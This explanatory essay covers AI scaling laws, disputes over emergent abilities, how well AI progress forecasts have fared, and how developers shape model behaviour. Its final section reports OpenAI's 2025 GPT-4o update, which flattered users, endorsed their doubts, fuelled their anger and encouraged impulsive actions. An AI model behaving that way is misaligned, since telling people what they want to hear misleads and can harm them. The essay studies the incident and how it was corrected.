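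A staged release helps much less with bad behaviour that takes months to appear, because a one-day trial will miss it however many copies the company runs. A proof like the one for seL4 can't rule out such behaviour yet, because nobody has a mathematical specification of good behaviour to check a model against.

Going back to an earlier version may not be enough either. A company that keeps the old weights can restore the previous model quickly, but this doesn't undo what the newer model has already done. In 2024 the owners of the crashed computers could at least see which ones they had to repair. If a company discovered a serious fault in a model after months of using it to write code, choose training data and score its successor, it would have to work out which of the results it could still trust, and might have to retrain every later model. If someone had copied the weights in the meantime,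 the company could not withdraw the model at all.

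## What scaling laws predict and what they miss

A company that knew in advance what a new model could do would have less to fix after releasing it. Scaling laws forecast a model's loss, which is its average error in guessing the next word, and they can be far more accurate than software planners' estimates of cost and time. But they don't directly forecast what a developer mostly wants to know, which is whether the model will be able to run experiments or break into computers.

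### The formula and how developers fit it

In its simplest form, a scaling law relates the final loss $L$ to the amount of computation $C$ used in training:

$$L(C) = aC^{-b} + c$$

The constant $c$ is the error that remains however long the training lasts, because even a perfect predictor can't know which name follows "She called her daughter". The other term is the error that more computation can remove. It equals $a$ at one unit of computation, and $b$ determines how quickly it shrinks.

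An invented example with three small runs shows how the fitting works. Runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of computation end with losses of 3.70, 3.10 and 2.68. The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.60 and the second by 0.42, which is 0.7 times as much. If each further tenfold increase brings 0.7 times the improvement of the one before, the remaining improvements add up to 0.98, so the loss approaches a floor of 1.70. A run with a million units, 10,000 times as many as the largest run here, should end at about 1.94.

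Small measurement errors matter a great deal when extrapolating this far. If the third run had ended at 2.70, the same arithmetic would put the floor at 1.90 and the forecast at 2.06. Developers therefore train many more models than the arithmetic requires and use a program to find the values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ that best fit all the results.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, showed that loss follows such curves, in some cases across more than seven factors of ten. They left out the floor, though they expected the curves to flatten eventually. With the best choice of model size, loss fell with computation $C$ in proportion to $C^{-0.05}$. Ten times as much computation lowered the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much. The depth and width of the network hardly mattered.

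### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a well-known test of this method. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any results from that run, the company predicted the model's final loss on internal code excluded from the training data. It did this by fitting a formula that levels off at a minimum loss to the results of models trained the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The prediction was very close to the actual loss.

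Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI also recorded forecasts of how often it would write correct programs for HumanEval, a benchmark of Python exercises. It based the forecasts on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one OpenAI chose to plot, and almost as accurate for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

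The method did predict how much a useful skill would improve, but only on problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once, given enough attempts. It gave no information about problems that small models always failed. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict and said it planned to register forecasts for more abilities before training large models.

### How Chinchilla changed the advice on model size

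A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of it to make the model larger. With ten times the computation, they advised making the model 5.5 times larger and the text only 1.8 times longer. This advice influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold budget. One of their three methods used a more detailed formula:

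$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens, the words and parts of words in the training text. $E$ is the floor, the second term is the extra error from limited model size, and the last is the extra error from limited training. Since training takes about $6ND$ operations, a developer with a fixed budget can reduce one of these two extra errors only by increasing the other.

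To test their conclusion, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter as many weights and was trained on more than four times as much text. The losses below come from putting each model's number of weights and amount of training text into the formula, with constants that other researchers later corrected. MMLU is a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects.

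| Model | Weights | Tokens | Error from limited size | Error from limited text | Predicted loss | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.00 | 60.0 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 | 67.6 |

The predicted losses differ by little more than 1 percent, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher. Some other training details also differed, but the comparison suggests that the slow fall in loss is a poor guide to how quickly skills improve.

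In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) used more than 900 training runs to find out why the earlier advice from Kaplan and colleagues had been wrong. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the computation in the network's last layer, which is a large share of the total in small models. They had also given small models too long a warm-up, the opening phase in which the training steps gradually get bigger, and had not tuned the training settings separately for each model size. When Porian and colleagues corrected all three problems, their results agreed with Chinchilla's. The way the steps shrink later in training, which Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected was the cause, mattered little.

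Such mistakes grow as forecasts extrapolate further. If training compute increases a thousandfold, the 2020 advice implies a model about 155 times larger, and the 2022 advice implies one about 32 times larger.

Even the Chinchilla paper contained a faulty fit. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed much of the original data from a published chart and found that the values reported for the formula did not match it. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the error worse. The faulty values implied training on about 70 tokens per weight, while the Chinchilla paper's other two methods and the corrected fit all supported about 20. The reported margins of error were so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The Chinchilla paper's main advice still held, but no one published a correction for two years,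 even though the formula was one of the most influential in the field.

Developers now often depart from that advice because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a large one. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) notes that Meta trained its 70-billion-weight Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, over ten times the amount recommended under Chinchilla's rule.

The scaling curves of 2020 were smooth, but they did not show that there was a much better way to use the compute budget. A scaling law forecasts what one training recipe will achieve at a larger scale, so a company whose agents keep changing the recipe would have to keep refitting the curve. Refitting need not take long, because the test runs can be thousands of times smaller than the final one. But Porian and colleagues found that better warm-up and other training settings lowered the loss considerably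 in small models and only marginally in larger ones. Agents that judge changes by small runs could therefore adopt many improvements that almost vanish at full size.

### Why predictable error does not give predictable skills

The loss is an average over many tokens, few of which relate to any particular skill, so a model could become much better at chemistry while the loss barely changed. Many useful tasks also require a long series of correct steps, and one mistake can spoil the result.

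Suppose an answer takes 20 steps, the model gets each step right with probability $p$, and mistakes are independent. The chance that the whole answer is right is $p^{20}$.

| Accuracy per step (%) | Loss per step | Chance that all 20 steps are right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.11 | 12 |
| 95 | 0.05 | 36 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 82 |

Accuracy per step rises by a tenth from the first row to the last, while success on the whole task rises almost sevenfold. At 80 percent accuracy per step, the model would succeed about once in 87 attempts, so a 50-question test would more often than not record no successes. Real mistakes aren't independent, since one can cause another and a model may correct its own mistakes. Even so, success on the whole task can change much faster than accuracy on each step.

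In principle, a developer can allow for this. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) starts from the assumption that the loss on every token of the right answer falls towards zero as the same power of model size. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens then gives a success rate of

$$P(N) = e^{-kN^{-\alpha}}$$

where $k$ is larger for longer or harder answers. The negative logarithm of the success rate is therefore a power law, the same form that OpenAI used for HumanEval. If that logarithm halves with each tenfold increase in size, a series of models might have success rates of 0.01, 1, 10, 32, 56 and 75 percent. On an ordinary benchmark, the skill would seem to come from nowhere at about the third model. Someone who had measured the first three rates accurately could have forecast the rest, but measuring a rate of 0.01 percent takes tens of thousands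 of attempts.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022, many researchers thought that some abilities appeared without warning as models grew. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, GPT-3 models could hardly add three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion weights. The largest GPT-3, when shown one worked example, also did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be at fault, but Google's PaLM later passed the test at 540 billion weights without the major redesign they had proposed.

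Wei and colleagues already knew that the scoring might be part of the explanation. On six tasks where scores stayed flat, they found that the loss on the right answers was falling even in small models. But they couldn't predict from this the model size at which scores would start to rise, and some of the jumps occurred on tasks with no long chain of steps.

The following year, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these sudden jumps in ability were due to how the tasks were scored. More than 92 percent of the claimed cases on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing scores, one for choosing the right option and one for matching an answer exactly. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, the jumps became smooth curves. With more test questions, even the small models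 did better than chance. They also made image-recognition models seem to gain abilities suddenly by using harsher scores.

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) used the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable" in its article about this work. That goes well beyond the paper, in which Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they don't rule out emergent abilities. A smooth measure also helps only if the developer has chosen it and applied it to the right task beforehand. And sometimes the all-or-nothing score is what matters, such as whether a program for copying a model's weights to another computer works.

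Later experiments found jumps that persisted when the scoring method changed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and tested them on 12 benchmarks. On eight, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which contain exam questions and mathematical word problems, models of every size answered at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. On the two exam benchmarks, the threshold remained when the researchers measured the probability of the right answer instead of counting correct choices. A developer who forecast the loss accurately might still not know, before training a model below 2.2, that scores would begin to improve there.

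Schaeffer also helped to show why smoother scores may not be enough. A model answers a multiple-choice question correctly if it gives the right option a higher probability than any wrong one. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 2 percent and the most likely wrong option 1 percent, and a larger model gives them 4 and 5 percent. The larger model gives the right option twice the probability but gets the question wrong. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured the correlation between computation and the probability of the right answer in a set of science questions. The correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions, but for only about 40 percent after taking the wrong options into account.

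Chance also affects whether a model gains an ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models trained to add numbers, identical except for random choices such as their starting weights. Some learned to handle longer numbers and others failed, with few in between. One could select a series of these models that improved smoothly or a series that jumped. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports a similar result for language models with 14 to 410 million weights, whose abilities appeared abruptly when they learned which earlier words to attend to.

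Suppose 30 percent of runs gain an ability at one model size and 70 percent at the next. A company that trains one model of each size has a 49 percent chance of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed. If that happened, the company would probably conclude that there was a threshold between the two sizes. The success rate can be predictable even when the result of a single run is not, but for very large models, few developers could afford enough repeated runs to measure that rate.

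These results partly support both sides. All-or-nothing scoring and short tests produced many of the reported jumps, but some abilities do appear abruptly in a particular model, at a point that is not visible in its average loss.

### Forecasting scores on particular tasks

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on 18 of them (39 percent) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated heavily or showed no trend.

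Even tasks that were predictable in one laboratory were not always predictable in another. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research projects had both used, and the trends differed on three. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one project but followed a clean curve in the other, which offered more answer choices. Measuring the loss on computer code instead of web text could also change which training data looked better. The study reused existing data, so the two projects may share unknown biases. Better methods could also raise the 39 percent figure.

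Average scores over many tasks are easier to forecast because some of the irregularities cancel out. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) confirms that scores on individual tasks are much noisier than the loss, and cites earlier work that found averages more predictable. A developer can therefore be fairly confident that a model will be better overall without knowing which tasks it will improve on.

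The three researchers behind the 39 percent figure have since helped develop a more accurate method. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to forecast a model's scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for the usual S-shaped curves, and it also worked on kinds of models it had not been trained on. This is a considerable advance, but the method needs scores from earlier in training, so it is more useful for forecasting the rest of a run than for deciding whether to start one. Its error could also be large on a task that matters for safety, even when the average error is small.

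For a few abilities, researchers can look for warning signs inside the model. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) predicted when particular abilities would appear in individual training runs, with ranges of uncertainty. A rule based on the training loss gave a median warning of only 50 training steps, too short to count as a forecast. But Howe's method covers only small models and abilities whose internal precursors researchers already know, so it can't predict an ability nobody has thought to look for.

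### Forecasts after reinforcement learning

Success rates in reinforcement learning need a different curve, because they can't exceed 100 percent and often level off sooner. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses an S-shaped formula, which one can write as

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the success rate at the start, and $A$ is its ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of computation at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and $B$ determines how steep the curve is. In a run that took 100,000 hours of processor time, the early part of the curve closely predicted the final result.

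Ceilings differ between training methods, and the method that scores higher at first may fall behind later. The table shows two hypothetical methods that both start at 20 percent, with $B = 1$. Method X has a ceiling of 60 percent and reaches half its gain after 10,000 hours. Method Y has a ceiling of 80 percent but takes 40,000 hours to reach half its gain.

| Processor hours | Method X (%) | Method Y (%) |
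|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40 | 32 |
| 30,000 | 50 | 46 |
| 90,000 | 56 | 62 |

An automated search that compared the methods after 10,000 or 30,000 hours would discard the better one. Fitting the whole curve could prevent this mistake if the search had enough results to estimate the ceilings. However, the curve only describes success on new problems of the same kind as the training problems, not what else the model has learned.

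*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with a lower loss after pretraining consistently scored higher after a given amount of reinforcement learning. The loss predicted these scores more closely than it predicted scores before reinforcement learning. So a developer may be able to use pretraining loss to predict which of two base models will eventually reason better.

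*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that few such studies exist, and its own experiments train an agent to play a game. Later training also makes computation alone a weaker guide to a model's abilities. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), models trained with similar amounts of computation can differ widely in reasoning and in following instructions. The paper therefore estimates the score attainable with a given amount of computation. For safety, this is more useful than the typical score, because precautions have to suit the strongest model that amount of computation might produce.

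### Before training, after training and after wide use

Before a large training run, a developer with a tested recipe can forecast the final loss closely. It can make rougher forecasts of average scores and of success rates on tasks that its smaller models sometimes complete. These forecasts are good enough to justify spending a great deal on the next model, which weakens the argument that poor foresight must make progress slow. But the developer can't use them to list the model's abilities in advance. If agents have changed the recipe, the developer needs new test runs even to forecast the loss.

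During the run, the developer can update its forecasts from partial results. It has to test the trained model to find out which of the less predictable tasks the model can do, whether the model has passed a threshold like the one at 2.2, and whether this run happened to produce an ability that another would have missed. Any precautions these abilities would require have to be in place before the tests, since the model may already have the abilities by then. None of these forecasts cover how the model will tend to behave.

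People discover some of a model's abilities only by using it in ways its developer didn't try. Wei and colleagues wrote that researchers probably didn't know the full range of tasks that language models could perform from a few examples, because nobody had explicitly trained the models for those tasks. Researchers also discovered that large models solved more mathematical word problems if the prompt showed them how to write out the intermediate steps. This technique required no change to the weights, and it helped only models with more than roughly 100 billion weights. A developer that tested such a model without the technique would have underestimated how well it could solve these problems.

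Wide use of a model reveals rare cases mainly because it involves so many requests. If one request in a million reveals a dangerous ability, a test with 10,000 requests has about a 1 percent chance of finding it. In a service that handles 100 million requests a day, the ability would appear about 100 times on the first day. A company that uses a new model only internally, to build the next one, gets much less of this evidence before the successor is ready.

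## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Developers can use a scaling law to predict roughly what loss a larger model will have, but not when models will be able to do a researcher's job. Predicting that date requires judgement, and forecasters usually extend a trend in test scores. Enough of these forecasts have now come due to check them. Most underestimated how fast test scores would rise, especially in mathematics, while forecasts of AI replacing people at work tended to be too fast.

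### Contests, surveys and panels

In August 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest to predict the best scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7 percent. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022 and about 52 percent by June 2025. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) reports that a model reached 50.3 percent within the first year. The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, but overestimated it on a test of recognising images altered to fool the model.

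In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament for specialists and for superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median specialist expected it in 2030. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The institute's review, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), also reports that superforecasters had given only a 9 percent chance to scores on the MATH benchmark as high as those of June 2025, while specialists had given 21 percent.

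The institute now runs a standing panel called LEAP. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer who joined the panel in August 2025, compares its forecasts with what happened. He predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most of the panel gave. Models reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

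Respondents to a survey by the website AI Digest about AI progress in 2025 overestimated progress on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified but underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the survey as a way to track a view of the future similar to the one in AI 2027.

| Made | Forecaster | Quantity | Forecast | Result |
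|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2021 | Steinhardt's contest | MATH score, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Aug 2021 | Steinhardt's contest | MMLU score, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Aug 2021 | Steinhardt's contest | Accuracy on altered images, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Olympiad gold | 2035 | July 2025 |
| 2022 | Specialists | Olympiad gold | 2030 | July 2025 |
| Dec 2024 | Over 1,000 AI researchers | AI solves an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | About 2054 | Sept 2026 |
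| Winter 2024–25 | AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 81% |
| Mar 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI-written share of code, Sept 2025 | 90% | Not reached |
| Apr 2025 | AI 2027 | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Apr 2025 | AI 2027 | Largest AI company's annualised revenue, Sept 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Aug 2025 or later | LEAP panel | Task length at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours | Passed in April 2026 |
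| Jan 2026 | Ajeya Cotra, METR | Task length at 50% success, end of 2026 | 24 hours | About a work week by Nov 2026 |

These twelve mistakes are not independent. Todd says his early forecasts were too slow mainly because progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether it would stay fast. He often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Many other forecasters probably did something similar, so the misses of 2025 and 2026 may all come from the same surprise. But forecasters in Steinhardt's contest, which took place before the speed-up, also underestimated the results of both language-model tests.

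Todd's second explanation is that he misread low scores. Suppose a model's odds of solving a problem double every three months, starting from a score of 2 percent. After six months the score is 7.5 percent, and a straight line through those two points predicts 24 percent after two years. The actual score would be 84 percent. Forecasters who extrapolate in percentage points will therefore underestimate future scores on almost any new and difficult benchmark, even when the odds grow at a steady rate.

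Two recent benchmarks show how much the pace of AI progress can vary. On Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, the best model scored about 5 percent in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects, Phan and colleagues (2025), who created it, reported a best score of 8 percent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 74.2 percent for a model with tools. The odds of a right answer doubled about every six weeks on the first benchmark and about every four months on the second. Both had looked nearly impossible at the start, and the starting scores did not indicate that progress would be faster on one than on the other.

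### How METR measures task length

Benchmarks that fill up in a year are awkward for long-range forecasts. METR's time horizon avoids part of this problem by using human working time, which has no upper limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve, which one can write as

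$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where $P$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $k$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is $h$, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures difficulty, not how long the model works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. Nor does it mean that every task of that length is a coin toss. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

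In March 2025, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used more tasks, found almost the same doubling time for the whole period but only 89 days for models since 2024. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that the doubling time was still about 3.6 months in November 2026. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. From there, doubling every seven months would have brought the best model to about six and a half hours by September 2026, while doubling every 3.6 months would have brought it to about 39 hours, close to the work week that Faisal gives for GPT-6 Astra.

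METR noted in its first paper that progress might have sped up in 2024, but only six data points supported this. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons had recently been doubling every three and a half months. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because companies could not keep increasing their spending on reinforcement learning as fast. METR's November results show no sign of a slowdown yet. In January, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours, but she withdrew that forecast less than two months later in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and she now guessed that the time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

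### Why the longest measurements are uncertain

METR's 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's task suite contained few long tasks, and the model could do most of them at least some of the time. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. In May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

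Time horizon estimates are also sensitive to small changes in a model's measured success rate. Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time on 12-hour tasks, but Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* that it succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about one hour. Its success rate therefore falls very slowly as tasks get longer, and raising that rate by five percentage points moves the 50 percent horizon from 12 hours to about 17. A few broken tasks or a choice in the analysis could have that effect. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent.

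The growth rate is much more certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis treats human times and found that this never changed the doubling time by more than 10 percent. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were wrong by as much as people differ from one another. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would move the date a model reaches a given horizon by only about four months. METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the growth rate, and the check could not rule this out.

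*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) raises a different doubt. It finds that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 started at under 4 minutes, so part of the rapid growth since 2023 may come from passing through this easier range, but that can't explain the growth from one hour to a work week.

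### How AI 2027 compares with events

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) included enough numbers in *AI 2027* for people to check the scenario later. They considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all mental work, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In early 2026 their own organisation, the AI Futures Project, graded the predictions for 2025 and concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace.

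That figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Counting each one equally gives 75 percent, but 7 of the 15 were about computing power. Individual results varied widely. SWE-bench Verified made only about a fifth of the predicted gain by mid-2025, while OpenAI's annualised revenue slightly beat the prediction, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. METR's 80 percent horizon was growing at 104 percent of the expected pace by one comparison and 66 percent by another. The two differ because the curve originally published with the scenario contained an error.

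Later assessments were higher. Todd cites an August 2026 update that put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI's speedup of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario, if METR's estimate for Anthropic was right.

The forecasters' expected dates also shifted, moving later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, the group expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. These shifts were partly a matter of judgement. In April, Kokotajlo cut the task length that he thought automated coding would require from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the task length AI can handle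 doubles every four months, this change alone makes the date about six months earlier. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says it is unclear whether any finite task length would be enough.

### Test scores and effects in the world

The most premature forecasts were mostly about work. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists four prominent misses: that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, that it would be smarter than any person by the end of 2025, and that agents would join the workforce that year. The site selects the most prominent predictions, so its record of one hit in five is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Amodei's forecast about code was wrong mainly about timing. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) recounts that in March 2025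 he expected it to come true within three to six months, and that the share of code written by AI at his own company later passed 80 percent.

Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he says they were right. AI assisted with 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025, slightly more than the 4 percent most of them expected. AI revenue is the main exception among measures of real-world impact. It grew faster than nearly everyone predicted, so companies evidently find AI worth paying for long before it replaces many of their staff.

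One reason for the gap is that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can check. METR added more open-ended tasks in November 2026, including designing new tests for AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates from other benchmarks that the best model had an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. Data from real work inside OpenAI and Google imply horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Part of that gap may arise because the 26.7 hours was converted from other benchmarks rather than measured, and because some requests at work are impossible for anyone. If more than one request in five were impossible, no model could reach 80 percent at any length. Still, these problems are unlikely to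 explain a gap of more than a hundredfold, and METR's figure should not be read as the length of job that a company can safely hand over.

The same gap between scores and work affects forecasts of AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares the investor Nathan Benaich's prediction of AGI in 2027 with the LEAP panel's median of 2050. Only the panel's forecast is specific enough to grade, because Benaich's prediction didn't define AGI. The panel had to predict when AI would beat top experts at 90 percent of non-physical tasks for at most five times the cost of a person.

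### Which way the errors lean

Forecasts of AI test scores have tended to be too low. This tendency is strongest in mathematics, where software can check the answers, and weakest in coding, where two forecasts of the same benchmark were too high. Among the groups Todd compared, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and AI researchers somewhat less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The best-known errors in forecasting AI's effects on jobs, however, were overestimates.

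Random errors and consistent bias in forecasts call for different precautions. Suppose a company expects a model to reach a dangerous capability in 12 months, and its past forecast errors have a standard deviation of four months, with capabilities arriving early as often as late. To be ready in 95 percent of cases, it has to finish its precautions by month 5.4 ($12 - 1.65 \times 4$). If capabilities have also tended to arrive four months sooner than forecast, the deadline is month 1.4. A company that needs five months to prepare could just meet the first deadline, but would have to delay the model in the second case. Asking more forecasters would reduce random errors but not mistakes they all share.

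A company could move all its dates earlier, but forecasts may not keep erring on the late side. Todd says his forecasts improved once he corrected for the faster trend, but someone who keeps making that correction after the trend slows will predict progress too early. Preparing too early costs money and delays useful products, but that is usually a smaller loss than having a dangerous model and no safeguards.

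Tying precautions to measured capability is safer than tying them to a date, and acting on test scores is safer than waiting for effects on jobs, which have come later. But the trigger has to be low enough to measure. In May 2026, a company that planned to act at a horizon of 40 hours could not have told from METR's tasks whether a model had passed it. Acting at 16 hours, the limit of what METR considered reliable, would have given the company nearly five months' notice before models reached 40 hours at the recent pace.

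## How reliably developers shape model behaviour

A company that knows what a model can do still has to make it behave well. Developers usually write down how the model should behave, turn that description into scores for training, test the trained model, and monitor what it does once people use it. OpenAI calls its description the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. No description covers every situation, the scores only approximate the description, and the tests cover a tiny part of the situations that arise in use.

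### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It did so even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's written guidelines for model behaviour, already discouraged sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's flattery to the scores used in training. In reinforcement learning, the company scored each answer on several measures, including correctness, safety and whether users liked it, and combined the scores. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had tested this and several other changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the influence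 of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

Suppose, for example, that a frank answer gets 8 out of 10 on the main score and 5 from users, while a flattering answer gets 6 and 8. If the main score counts for 80 percent, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 7.4 to 6.4. If the two count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7 to 6.5, and training will make answers like it more common, even though nobody at the company has decided that flattery is good.

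The update did well in automated tests, including tests of behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. These results were weak safeguards against sycophancy, because OpenAI had no release test for it and a trial that counts thumbs-up ratings will tend to favour a flattering model. The safety tests that could block a release mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the good results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

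Within two days, by Sunday 27 April, real use had made it clear to OpenAI that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and committed to letting concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good.

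This is a fair example of weak foresight with decent control. The company could recover quickly because the fault showed up in ordinary conversations, very many people were having them, and the old model was still available. It would lack the first two advantages if a fault appeared only when a model worked alone on a long task inside the company.

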